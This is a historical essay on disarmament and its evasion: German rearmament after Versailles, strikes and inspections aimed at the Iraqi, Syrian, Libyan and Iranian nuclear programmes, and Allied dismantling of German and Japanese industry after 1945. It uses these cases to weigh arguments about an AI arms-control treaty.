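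### What the inspectors removed

By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to a New York Times report that Tanner cites. To reduce Germany's capacity to make more, the inspectors also had thousands of gauges and tens of thousands of jigs destroyed at Krupp, the New Zealand editorial reported. Factories used gauges to measure identical parts and jigs to guide the cutting, so Krupp could not resume mass production simply by rehiring its workers.

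The best estimate of what Germany kept comes from its own army. In February 1927, a month after the inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the cabinet about the illegal stocks. He listed about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 guns, with enough ammunition for one day of battle, according to Burns and Urquidi. The hidden rifles equalled about 6 percent of the number destroyed by 1922, and the hidden machine guns about 12 percent. This comparison is rough because Germany may have made or imported some of the hidden weapons after the war. Heye also complained that the army had no tanks, pilots or gas weapons.

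Historians disagree about whether to call this a success. According to its publisher, Routledge, Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I* (2006) argues that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten European security. Tanner thinks the political harm outweighed the gain in security, because foreign officers with the right to search any building reminded Germans of their defeat for years. These judgements are compatible, since Shuster is assessing Germany's military power and Tanner the stability of the peace. The evidence that Germany was weak in the 1920s is much stronger than the evidence that the inspections caused its later rearmament.

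### How much evasion added

Germany evaded the treaty partly by working abroad. The Soviet Union needed military technology, and Germany needed places to test forbidden weapons out of inspectors' sight. Tanner describes work on tanks at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and military aviation at Lipetsk. The German navy also subsidised a company in the Netherlands that kept up with submarine design. Burns and Urquidi suggest that using private companies abroad in this way may have allowed Germany to avoid the treaty's limits legally.

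At home, the army relied on private associations and border guards for extra men. The British General Staff believed that about 2 million members of these associations had some training by 1930, but that the army had illegally trained only about 7,000 men in 1929. The inspectors had made a more alarming estimate of the army itself in 1925, when they thought it had at least 180,000 soldiers and was discharging many early to make room for others.

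Little of this activity had produced usable weapons by the early 1930s. Burns and Urquidi cite research showing that in 1931 the German army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. In March 1933 it had enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. A plan to mobilise 21 divisions, about 300,000 men, had existed since 1925, but the army's weapons office considered it unrealistic because the army was so short of equipment. Even fully carried out, the plan would have given Germany fewer soldiers than France had in peacetime.

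Evasion did not speed up after the inspectors left. Burns and Urquidi summarise a study of German mobilisation plans by Berenice Carroll, who found no significant increase in the general level of rearmament. She points to several remaining deterrents: the limits had become part of German law, many Germans supported disarmament, foreign intelligence services were still watching, and governments did not want to endanger their diplomacy. Burns and Urquidi add that rearmament was expensive, especially after the Depression began.

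Troop numbers and weapons stocks may understate how much Germany gained from evasion. Tanner considers the research and testing more serious than the secret training, because they kept German industry from falling behind in military technology. When Hitler decided to expand the army, Germany had few finished weapons, but it had designs and some experienced specialists. This probably shortened rearmament, though none of the figures measure the time saved.

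In late 1933 Hitler ordered the army to expand to 300,000 men. This took about eighteen months because weapons and equipment were short, so the earlier destruction was still slowing Germany down. One estimate puts the army at 110,000 men in the autumn of 1933 and 240,000 a year later, while another gives 160,000 and 290,000. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would reintroduce conscription, and he set a new target of 36 divisions, or 550,000 men. Britain accepted a larger German navy in June, and in March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland.

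### Did the democracies know and fail to act?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, use Germany as a warning against an AI treaty with China. They argue that the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to punish them, so Germany kept cheating. They expect that China would also ignore its obligations, while American institutions would make the United States obey. Their only source on the German violations is a book by Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament.

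The Allies knew that Germany was violating the disarmament terms. The inspectors' findings had reached New Zealand by June 1925, when the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported hidden weapons and the military training of young Germans. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed Germany's military work in the Soviet Union. Later, British officers found a section called "Generalstab" (General Staff) in the German defence ministry's telephone directory, although the treaty had abolished that body. Burns and Urquidi conclude that ordinary intelligence gathering after 1927 was about as effective as the inspections had been.

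Germany faced consequences from 1921 to 1925, when the Allies first threatened to occupy the Ruhr and later delayed leaving Cologne. The claim that it faced none fits 1926 to 1932 better, but the Allies also had a reason for restraint. When the inspections ended, Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, a report from the period, he knew this was untrue, but the Allies had decided that Germany was weak enough for France to be safe. In 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, listed eight kinds of violation and still concluded that the German army was no threat to European peace. Germany's own records suggest that he was right at the time.

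From 1933 the charge is much stronger. That summer France compiled a dossier on German rearmament and asked Britain to check it. Britain delayed for months because it hoped to save a disarmament conference in Geneva and thought accusing Germany would wreck it. The foreign secretary, John Simon, also said that much of Britain's evidence came from secret sources and could not be used as public proof. In January 1934 Britain warned France that taking the case to the League of Nations would bring the two countries into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped the idea. Three months later the Foreign Office admitted that it had been inclined to ignore the violations.

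Lack of will was only part of the explanation. Many British officials had come to regard the treaty as unfair, partly because the Allies had presented German disarmament as the first step towards general arms limits, which they then failed to agree on. French leaders also overestimated Germany's strength, which made enforcement look more dangerous than it was. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, but that figure included members of Nazi organisations, many of whom had only part-time training.

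Dodge and Hochberg also argue that an AI treaty would be almost impossible to verify effectively, because the same model can write a legal brief or plan a cyberattack without any visible change in what a country owns. Germany's case gives this argument little support, since the Allies detected the important violations and failed mainly to respond to them. But governments can hide software more easily than artillery, so the Allies' success in detecting violations is little reassurance that an AI treaty could be verified.

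Dodge and Hochberg recommend strict export controls instead of a treaty, since the United States could impose them without China's consent. But controls need sustained political will too. Dodge and Hochberg write that restricted chips were allegedly diverted through Singapore and that Chinese organisations have sought access to other restricted chips through cloud services, and they blame weak enforcement.

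### Anger, fear and opportunity

Secret evasion and open breakout may have different causes. In a breakout, a state stops complying and rapidly rebuilds the capacity it was forbidden to have. This is usually easier to date than the start of secret evasion.

Many Prussian officers were angry enough to want to join Austria's war against France in 1809. Major Ferdinand von Schill led his cavalry regiment out of Berlin to start an uprising, but the king refused to support him, and Schill died in the fighting. Fear was probably greatest in 1811, when the Prussian government worried that Napoleon might abolish the state. It began to rearm, as the insecurity explanation would predict, but backed down when he objected. Prussia openly defied the terms only after Napoleon had lost his army, so opportunity best explains the timing. Anger may help explain why so many Prussians then volunteered.

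Russia's fear of attack was especially strong in 1863. Britain, France and Austria protested against its suppression of a Polish uprising, and Russia sent warships to New York and San Francisco, partly so that the British navy could not trap them in port if war began. Russia still complied with the Black Sea clauses. It renounced them in 1870, when France was losing its war with Prussia and an attack on Russia was much less likely. Russia's long campaign against the clauses shows that it resented them, but until then it avoided a serious risk of war over them.

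Germany's evasion fits insecurity better than anger. In 1921 the army supported irregular forces against Polish insurgents in Upper Silesia, and Burns and Urquidi find that efforts to get round the treaty became systematic only after the occupation of the Ruhr. The occupation caused both great anger and fear, so the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more. But planning for a short war with Poland, whose army was more than twice the size Germany was allowed, suggests fear. Nationalist politicians drew on both emotions by claiming that the Allies wanted to leave Germany permanently defenceless against France, according to *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* in the online archive German History in Documents and Images.

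Germany complied with most of the limits for several years after outside inspections ended in 1927, while the Allies could still have punished a serious breach. Concessions did not stop it from later abandoning them. Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and in December 1932 the other powers accepted Germany's claim to equal rights in principle. If Germany had rearmed mainly out of fear, these concessions should have reduced the pressure to do so, although Hitler came to power too soon after the second one for a clean test.

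Hitler seems to have waited to rearm openly until it was less risky. Germany hoped to recover the Saar, a coal-mining region under League of Nations administration, and a major violation of the Treaty of Versailles might have led France to occupy it. The Saar voted to rejoin Germany in January 1935 and returned on 1 March. Hitler announced that Germany had an air force eight days later, and he announced conscription a week after that. Germany's army was still smaller than France's, so he was relying mainly on French and British reluctance to fight.

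## What happened when weapons programmes were bombed or stripped?

Air strikes have delayed some nuclear programmes, but they can also make the attacked state want a bomb more. The inspectors who dismantled Iraq's programme after its defeat in 1991 had a more lasting effect, and Iraq still had no nuclear programme when the United States invaded in 2003. Israeli and American strikes did heavy damage in Iran in June 2025, but inspectors have not been able to account for its enriched uranium since.

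Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for taking away a technology like advanced AI, because they also depend on scarce equipment and expert staff. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion, and centrifuges or other machines must raise that share to about 90 percent. Airstrikes can destroy the machines, but the engineers who built them usually survive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

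| Case | What outsiders did | Effect on capacity | Effect on determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Iraq lost one possible route to a bomb, with a disputed delay | Rose within months and stayed high until 1991 |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | War, inspections and sanctions | Fell to almost nothing by 1994 and did not recover | Saddam Hussein apparently kept the ambition but did not act on it |
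| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria is not known to have built another | No clear sign of a change |
| Libya, 2003–11 | Pressure and a negotiated surrender | Libya gave up its equipment and material | No known attempt to restart |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Air strikes, then a longer war | Heavy damage, but an unknown amount of uranium remains | Harder line on inspections, with no announced decision to build a bomb |

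### What Israel destroyed at Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. France had supplied the reactor along with a smaller one, and the pair became known as Osirak. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

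Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argued in 2005 that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA thought it could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so the time to a first bomb's worth of plutonium would have been:

CIA estimate: 5 ÷ 1 = 5 years

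Israeli estimate: 5 ÷ 8 = about 7 months

The US Congressional Research Service was more doubtful and put the likely time at 10 to 30 years. All these estimates assume Iraq could have evaded inspections. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Reiter expects the French would have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

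Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics thought Iraq could have done weapons work between inspections or kept inspectors out. Iraq had shut them out for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. But some French technicians stayed on site, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

### How the raid changed Iraq's programme

Using Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid on Osirak had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iranians.global quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". According to her 2010 article, quoted in the New Statesman, Iraq set up a clandestine programme in September 1981, three months after the raid,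 with its own staff, generous funding and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

Reiter describes a similar change, in which Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and 400 million dollars to 7,000 scientists and 10 billion dollars. These totals may be unreliable, because knowledge of the programme comes partly from Iraqi scientists' memoirs, which conflict. Several people who knew one of the scientists, Khidhir Hamza, have accused him of exaggerating or inventing parts of his story.

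Iraq also became better at hiding its work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have revealed Iraq's intentions. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq built other facilities they knew nothing about. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing.

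Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how serious Iraq was about building a bomb before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one, but his source is Hamza's memoir. Both accounts could be right if the order had led to little organised work by 1981.

Iraq also had other reasons to want a bomb. It had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) notes that Iraq had worried about Iran's nuclear plans in the 1970s. Some of the later growth might have happened without the raid. But Saddam reorganised the programme within three months and gave Israeli attacks as his reason, so the raid probably explains much of the change. His reason also suggests that he acted more from insecurity than from resentment, although he did complain that Israel could have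 nuclear weapons and Iraq could not.

### Did the raid still buy time?

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best one. Tamsett argues that Israel forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which posed so many engineering and supply problems that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

Reiter replies that inspections had already blocked the plutonium route. Tamsett also assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq was also making progress with uranium. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Iraq had not yet solved several bomb-design problems, so Reiter doubts that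 it would have had a weapon by 1991 even if Israel had never attacked.

Tamsett suggests that without the raid on Osirak, Iraq might have put its money into secret reactors instead. Iraq began work on a secret reactor in 1985, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Reiter thinks Iraq started it only because France would not rebuild Osirak.

The raid therefore delayed an Iraqi bomb only if Iraq would otherwise have evaded French oversight or built a secret reactor during the 1980s. Both seem unlikely but possible. Israel may have reduced a small risk of an Iraqi bomb in the 1980s and increased a larger one in the 1990s. It escaped the larger risk because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

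### When strikes have worked

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarise their research on the results of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, including Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War and Iraqi raids on Iran in the 1980s. Peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programmes modestly. Wartime attacks delayed them less, because the attackers often missed important targets or did not know where they were.

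Only two of these attacks came in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor. There is therefore very little evidence that peacetime attacks work, especially as historians dispute one of the two cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps think the conditions of an attack matter more than the average effect. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had concentrated their facilities in one place and needed foreign help to replace them. France refused to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor after the raid, though the raid may not have been the only reason. Reiter notes that François Mitterrand, who wanted stricter controls on nuclear exports, had become president a few weeks earlier. The more successful attacks also came when the target was still far from a bomb, and attacks that early are the hardest to justify under international law.

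Braut-Hegghammer also thinks the target's stage of development matters. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, she suggests that a state with little equipment may decide that rebuilding costs too much. An attack on a state that is still learning to produce its own nuclear fuel could have mixed results. A state that has already mastered the process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade its leaders to build a bomb they had not yet decided on. She put Iran in this last group.

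Syria fits the pattern, because it had only one known reactor and apparently never replaced it. But the civil war that began in 2011 would have made replacing it difficult anyway. She presents the pattern as a hypothesis, and *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) reports that she warns against using Iraq to predict what would happen elsewhere.

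### Stripping Iraq after 1991

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one or two bombs from its reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA reported in 1995 that damage from the Gulf War had stopped this work before Iraq diverted any fuel. But the United States and its allies had bombed Iraq without knowing about many other sites in its nuclear programme. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare the programme and let inspectors destroy or remove it.

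Iraq first tried to hide most of its nuclear programme. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' 1998 compilation of IAEA reports, describes how Iraq buried enrichment equipment, dug it up and drove it from site to site. At one military camp, guards kept inspectors waiting at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. That September the inspectors found a large store of documents. Iraqi officials seized most of them for about six hours and removed those on weapons design, but the inspectors had already secured enough to prove that a site called Al Atheer was for developing and producing bombs.

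The inspectors had finished most of the destruction by November 1992. They blew up more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. The last weapons-usable fuel left Iraq in February 1994. Iraq kept hiding documents and some equipment until August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled the country and the government released much more information.

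The inspectors could not remove Iraq's experts. The IAEA warned in 1998 that many experienced staff remained, and that finding no forbidden activity did not prove there was none. Its inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

Iraq apparently did not use those four years to start again. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, according to the Arms Control Association. The group also judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since that year. Iraq's ability to rebuild the programme had declined over time, although many of the experts were still there. Defeat, the destruction of equipment and sanctions had therefore together suppressed the programme for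 twelve years.

It is less certain that the settlement would have lasted. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey, said that UN sanctions appeared to be "in free fall" by 2001 (Los Angeles Times, 2004). He also concluded that Saddam had kept his scientists and meant to restart his weapons programmes at a suitable time, partly to counter Iran (Christian Science Monitor, *A final take on Iraqi WMD*). President Bush called this a serious risk, while Democrats in Congress replied that intentions alone were not a growing danger. If Duelfer was right, Saddam was waiting for enforcement to weaken, as the opportunity explanation predicts. Because of the invasion, we cannot know what he would have done.

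Disarmament did not protect Saddam Hussein from the US invasion in 2003. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq cooperated extensively that year in a futile attempt to delay an invasion, and that the IAEA was able to document that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Iraq's deception in the early 1990s had made its later denials hard to believe, even though they were true. One lesson Kelley draws is that other governments may not accept that a state has disarmed successfully.

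### Libya's surrender and the fall of Gaddafi

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought centrifuges and bomb drawings from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Kelley says the nuclear programme was failing and that Libya gave it up after seeing what had happened to Iraq. The United States took away even a storage cylinder of uranium gas.

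Fear of invasion was probably only part of the reason Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Libya had wanted better relations with the West for years, and Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief lists it among the states that had offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for a rapprochement with the United States. Western governments had also intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts in October 2003, so Libya knew they had detected the programme.

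In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It did not promise to keep Muammar Gaddafi in power. When Libyans rose against him in February 2011 and he used force to stop them, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. The United States, Britain, France and their allies bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

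North Korea and Iran soon cited Libya as a warning against disarming. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the same month that Gaddafi had been wrong to hand over his nuclear equipment. These statements don't prove that what happened to Libya changed either government's policy. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and both governments had reason to justify choices they had already made.

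Gaddafi also probably could not have finished a bomb by 2011, and having one probably would not have stopped a rebellion. But two of the governments that had negotiated his disarmament helped to overthrow him less than eight years later. Whatever their reasons, this made the commitment problem worse for anyone asking another state to disarm. Libya is not known to have tried to rebuild the programme, so the main damage from its treatment was to later negotiations with other countries.

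### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed the limits. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By the usual measure of effort, enriching uranium to 60 percent is about 99 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade. A state that keeps such a stock could therefore make enough material for a bomb with far fewer centrifuges than it needed to produce the stock.

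In talks that spring the United States demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran refused, claiming a right to enrich for peaceful purposes. Israel attacked on 13 June. The United States joined nine days later and bombed the main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting stopped soon afterwards.

Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, but in July 2025 the Pentagon estimated one to two years. In November IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that the strikes had been devastating and had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but that Iran could rebuild because it still had the knowledge, as CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported. Before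 the strikes, the IAEA had said it had no indication of a systematic Iranian programme to build a bomb.

As of September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) had found no sign that Iran had moved enriched uranium away from the three main sites, but it could not say how much was at each site or exactly where it was. The strikes had destroyed three tunnel entrances at an underground enrichment site that the institute places in the mountain complex at Isfahan, and Iran had since regained access through at least one of them.

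### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never began, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, an Iranian account from the early weeks of the war, reports one attack on Natanz and at least three near the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Outside inspectors have not been able to check what the new attacks did to the enrichment sites.

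Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. They left during the first war and later returned to some sites, but not to the bombed ones. In September 2026 they could visit only Bushehr, Arab News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it still could not verify the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It also could not conclude that Iran had kept all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

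Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for June 2025, so the current amount is uncertain, and that a failure to verify material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. The uncertainty also covers equipment. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and still do not know exactly where it is, according to Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (2026). The strikes reduced Iran's capacity, but they also led Iran to stop the inspections that would have shown how much was left.

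Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. In early November 2026 it argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while the American military was threatening it. Fear of another strike would explain this position, since revealing where its uranium is would also show attackers where to bomb. But Iran may also be using the uncertainty about its uranium to bargain. Other countries' pressure on Iran is also limited. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, but at a session in October Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

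Iranian politicians have also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal would require three months' notice and would end Iran's obligation to accept routine inspections, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*. A lawmaker announced a fast-track bill to withdraw on 28 March 2026, while parliament was not meeting because of the war, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state-run Press TV, reported a new push on 20 September. Nine days later the deputy speaker said that parliament would consider withdrawal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). A senior member of parliament was still calling for withdrawal on 15 November,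 according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

Iran therefore remained in the treaty almost eight months after lawmakers introduced the first bill. In March, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed. Iran's leaders may be using the threats to put pressure on other governments, or they may fear that leaving would bring another attack. It is too early to know whether they have decided to build a bomb. Iraq stayed in the treaty after 1981 while it secretly worked on one, and inspectors discovered the scale of that work only ten years later.

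## Why did West Germany and Japan accept their defeat after 1945?

West Germany and Japan accepted their defeat mainly because they had no realistic way to reverse it and soon had good reasons not to try. Foreign armies occupied both countries, and by the time the occupations ended, each relied on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. Lenient terms probably helped to keep the peace, but the victors first planned to make both countries much weaker industrially and changed their minds only between 1946 and 1949.

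### Plans to shrink German industry

In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, proposed to prevent another war by splitting Germany up and stripping the Ruhr of its industry. President Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, endorsed a version of the Morgenthau Plan that month, but Roosevelt distanced himself after newspapers reported it, and it never became official policy.

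The plan influenced JCS 1067, the 1945 directive in which the American government ordered its commander in Germany not to revive the country's economy. But loopholes in the directive left him considerable freedom.

At Potsdam in summer 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to let Germany keep only the civilian industry it needed for an average European standard of living. In March 1946 the occupying powers turned this into a "level-of-industry plan", under which heavy industry would fall to half its 1938 level and the Allies would dismantle about 1,500 plants. The plan limited steel production to 5.8 million tons a year, about a quarter of the prewar level. Britain, whose zone contained most of the steelworks, had wanted a limit of 12 million tons, while the Soviet Union had argued for 3 million.

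The steel limit held back the rest of the economy because factories short of steel could not reach even their own permitted output. Germany was supposed to pay for imported food by exporting coal and light goods such as textiles, toys and beer. But until September 1947 the western Allies sold German coal abroad for $10.50 a ton, when the world price was $25 to $30.

In August 1947 Britain and the United States raised the steel limit in their zones to 10.7 million tons, and that autumn the western Allies cut the list of plants to be dismantled to 858. By 1950 they had removed equipment from 706, a little under half the number in the 1946 plan.

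The Allies also took patents, technical drawings and trade secrets. The historian John Gimbel valued what the Americans and British took at close to 10 billion dollars, a rough figure because the American government never tried to value it. The Allied law restricting research made German firms report their results in detail. A German report of May 1949 found that many firms preferred to do no research because they feared it would help their competitors.

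German politicians, trade unions and churches protested against dismantling, especially after the Allies had begun to talk about recovery. In March 1950, workers at the Salzgitter steelworks obstructed demolition until British troops moved in. The protesters mostly wanted to save jobs, and they did not start armed resistance.

Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, negotiated a compromise in the Petersberg Agreement of November 1949. The Allies took a number of large steel and synthetic fuel plants off the list of factories to be dismantled. In return, West Germany promised to stay demilitarised and joined the International Authority for the Ruhr, through which the Allies controlled the distribution of the region's coal and steel. The opposition leader, Kurt Schumacher, called Adenauer the "chancellor of the Allies". Attacks like this can make a government defy foreign terms, but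 Adenauer could point to the factories he had saved, and he won the next election comfortably.

### Reparations from Japan

In late 1945 President Truman sent Edwin Pauley, an oil executive, to decide which Japanese factories the Allies should remove. In a letter to General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, Pauley (1945) recommended taking half of Japan's capacity to make machine tools, the equipment of 20 shipyards, half of its coal-fired power stations and all the tools in its aircraft industry. He wanted to cut Japan's annual steel capacity from more than 11 million tons to 2.5 million, and pointed out that the country had used only 1.7 million tons of finished steel in 1930. In a press release, *Statement by Ambassador Edwin W. Pauley* (1945), he denied that this meant complete deindustrialisation. Truman (1945) approved his report that December.

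A newspaper editorial in *Press translations [Japan]. Editorial Series 0101* (1945) claimed that no one in Japan protested the removals. This is weak evidence of what people thought, because the occupation authorities censored the press.

The Allies removed little at first because they could not agree on how to share the equipment. Ohno's *United States Policy on Japanese War Reparations, 1945-1951* describes how each country on the Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body that set occupation policy, wanted the largest possible share. The Soviet Union also refused to count what it had already taken from Manchuria toward its share. Meanwhile, Japanese owners had little reason to maintain or invest in factories they might lose, so many plants deteriorated. In April 1947 the United States used its emergency powers to order the early transfer of 30 percent of the available equipment to China,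 the Philippines and the British and Dutch colonies in Asia.

The American government then asked two groups of businessmen, led by Clifford Strike and Percy Johnston, to reconsider how much Japan should lose. Ohno gives the value of the equipment each report would have removed:

| Report | War industries | Other industries | Total (million yen, 1939 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauley, 1945–46 | 1,476 | 990 | 2,466 |
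| Strike, 1948 | 1,476 | 172 | 1,648 |
| Johnston, 1948 | 560 | 102 | 662 |

The Strike report would have spared most of the civilian industry on Pauley's list but none of the war industries. The Johnston report would also have spared more than half of the war industries, and its total proposed removals were 73 percent below Pauley's.

In May 1949 the United States stopped the transfers. The Philippines had received equipment worth only 19 million yen. Its delegate, Carlos Romulo, accused the United States of helping to revive Japan's ability to wage war, according to Papers Past's *Reparations by Japan*, a newspaper report from that month. The lenient terms for Japan caused resentment in a country it had invaded.

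### Cyclotrons and aircraft

The occupation authorities also banned research on atomic energy. *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) explains how this led to the destruction of Japan's four cyclotrons, machines that accelerate atomic particles. In October 1945 the physicist Yoshio Nishina asked to use one for research in medicine, biology and metallurgy. The authorities agreed, but withdrew permission after consulting Washington. On 24 November army engineers began dismantling the cyclotrons in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto, and they dumped Nishina's two machines in Tokyo Bay.

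The destruction of the cyclotrons was apparently a mistake. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, had asked his staff to "secure" the machines, and someone seems to have taken this to mean destroying them. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945) reports that MacArthur's headquarters told reporters the order had come from a higher authority. American scientists protested, and the secretary of war later admitted the error.

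Nishina's research programme was the only one that stopped because the authorities objected to it. Other Japanese scientists avoided anything that might look like a violation. Low writes that Japanese physicists at first concentrated on theory, which did not need the missing machines, while Japan fell behind in experiments. But the United States soon helped the physicists it had restricted. Harry Kelly, an American physicist, spent four years helping to rebuild Japanese science, and from 1949 leading Japanese physicists worked at American universities and laboratories. An American officer who had delivered the order to destroy the Kyoto cyclotron returned in 1949, and the physicist who had been in charge of the cyclotron seemed to have forgiven him.

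In November 1945 the American-led occupation authorities banned Japan from building, owning or flying aircraft. The ban lasted until 1952, so Japanese manufacturers missed the years when jets began to replace propeller aircraft. They returned to military aviation partly by building American fighters under licence, which made them junior partners of the United States.

### Why the victors changed their policy

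The original plans were expensive for the victors. People in Germany averaged only about 1,080 calories a day in 1946–47, according to one estimate by the United Nations relief agency. By 1948 the United States and Britain had spent nearly $1.5 billion on food relief there. Former president Herbert Hoover toured Germany for Truman in 1947 and reported that it could become a farming country only if 25 million people died or moved away.

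The United States faced a similar problem in Japan. By May 1949 it had spent a billion dollars on food and medical supplies there (Otago Daily Times, 1949), in addition to occupation costs and other economic aid. The Johnston report warned that if the Allies removed factories Japan needed for its recovery, the United States would in effect be paying Japan's reparations.

Dismantling also harmed countries that were supposed to benefit from it. Dutch farmers had to destroy crops they would normally have sold to Germany. Several countries offered food in exchange for German coal and steel, but the Allies blocked the trade. Many American officials concluded that Europe could not recover without German industry.

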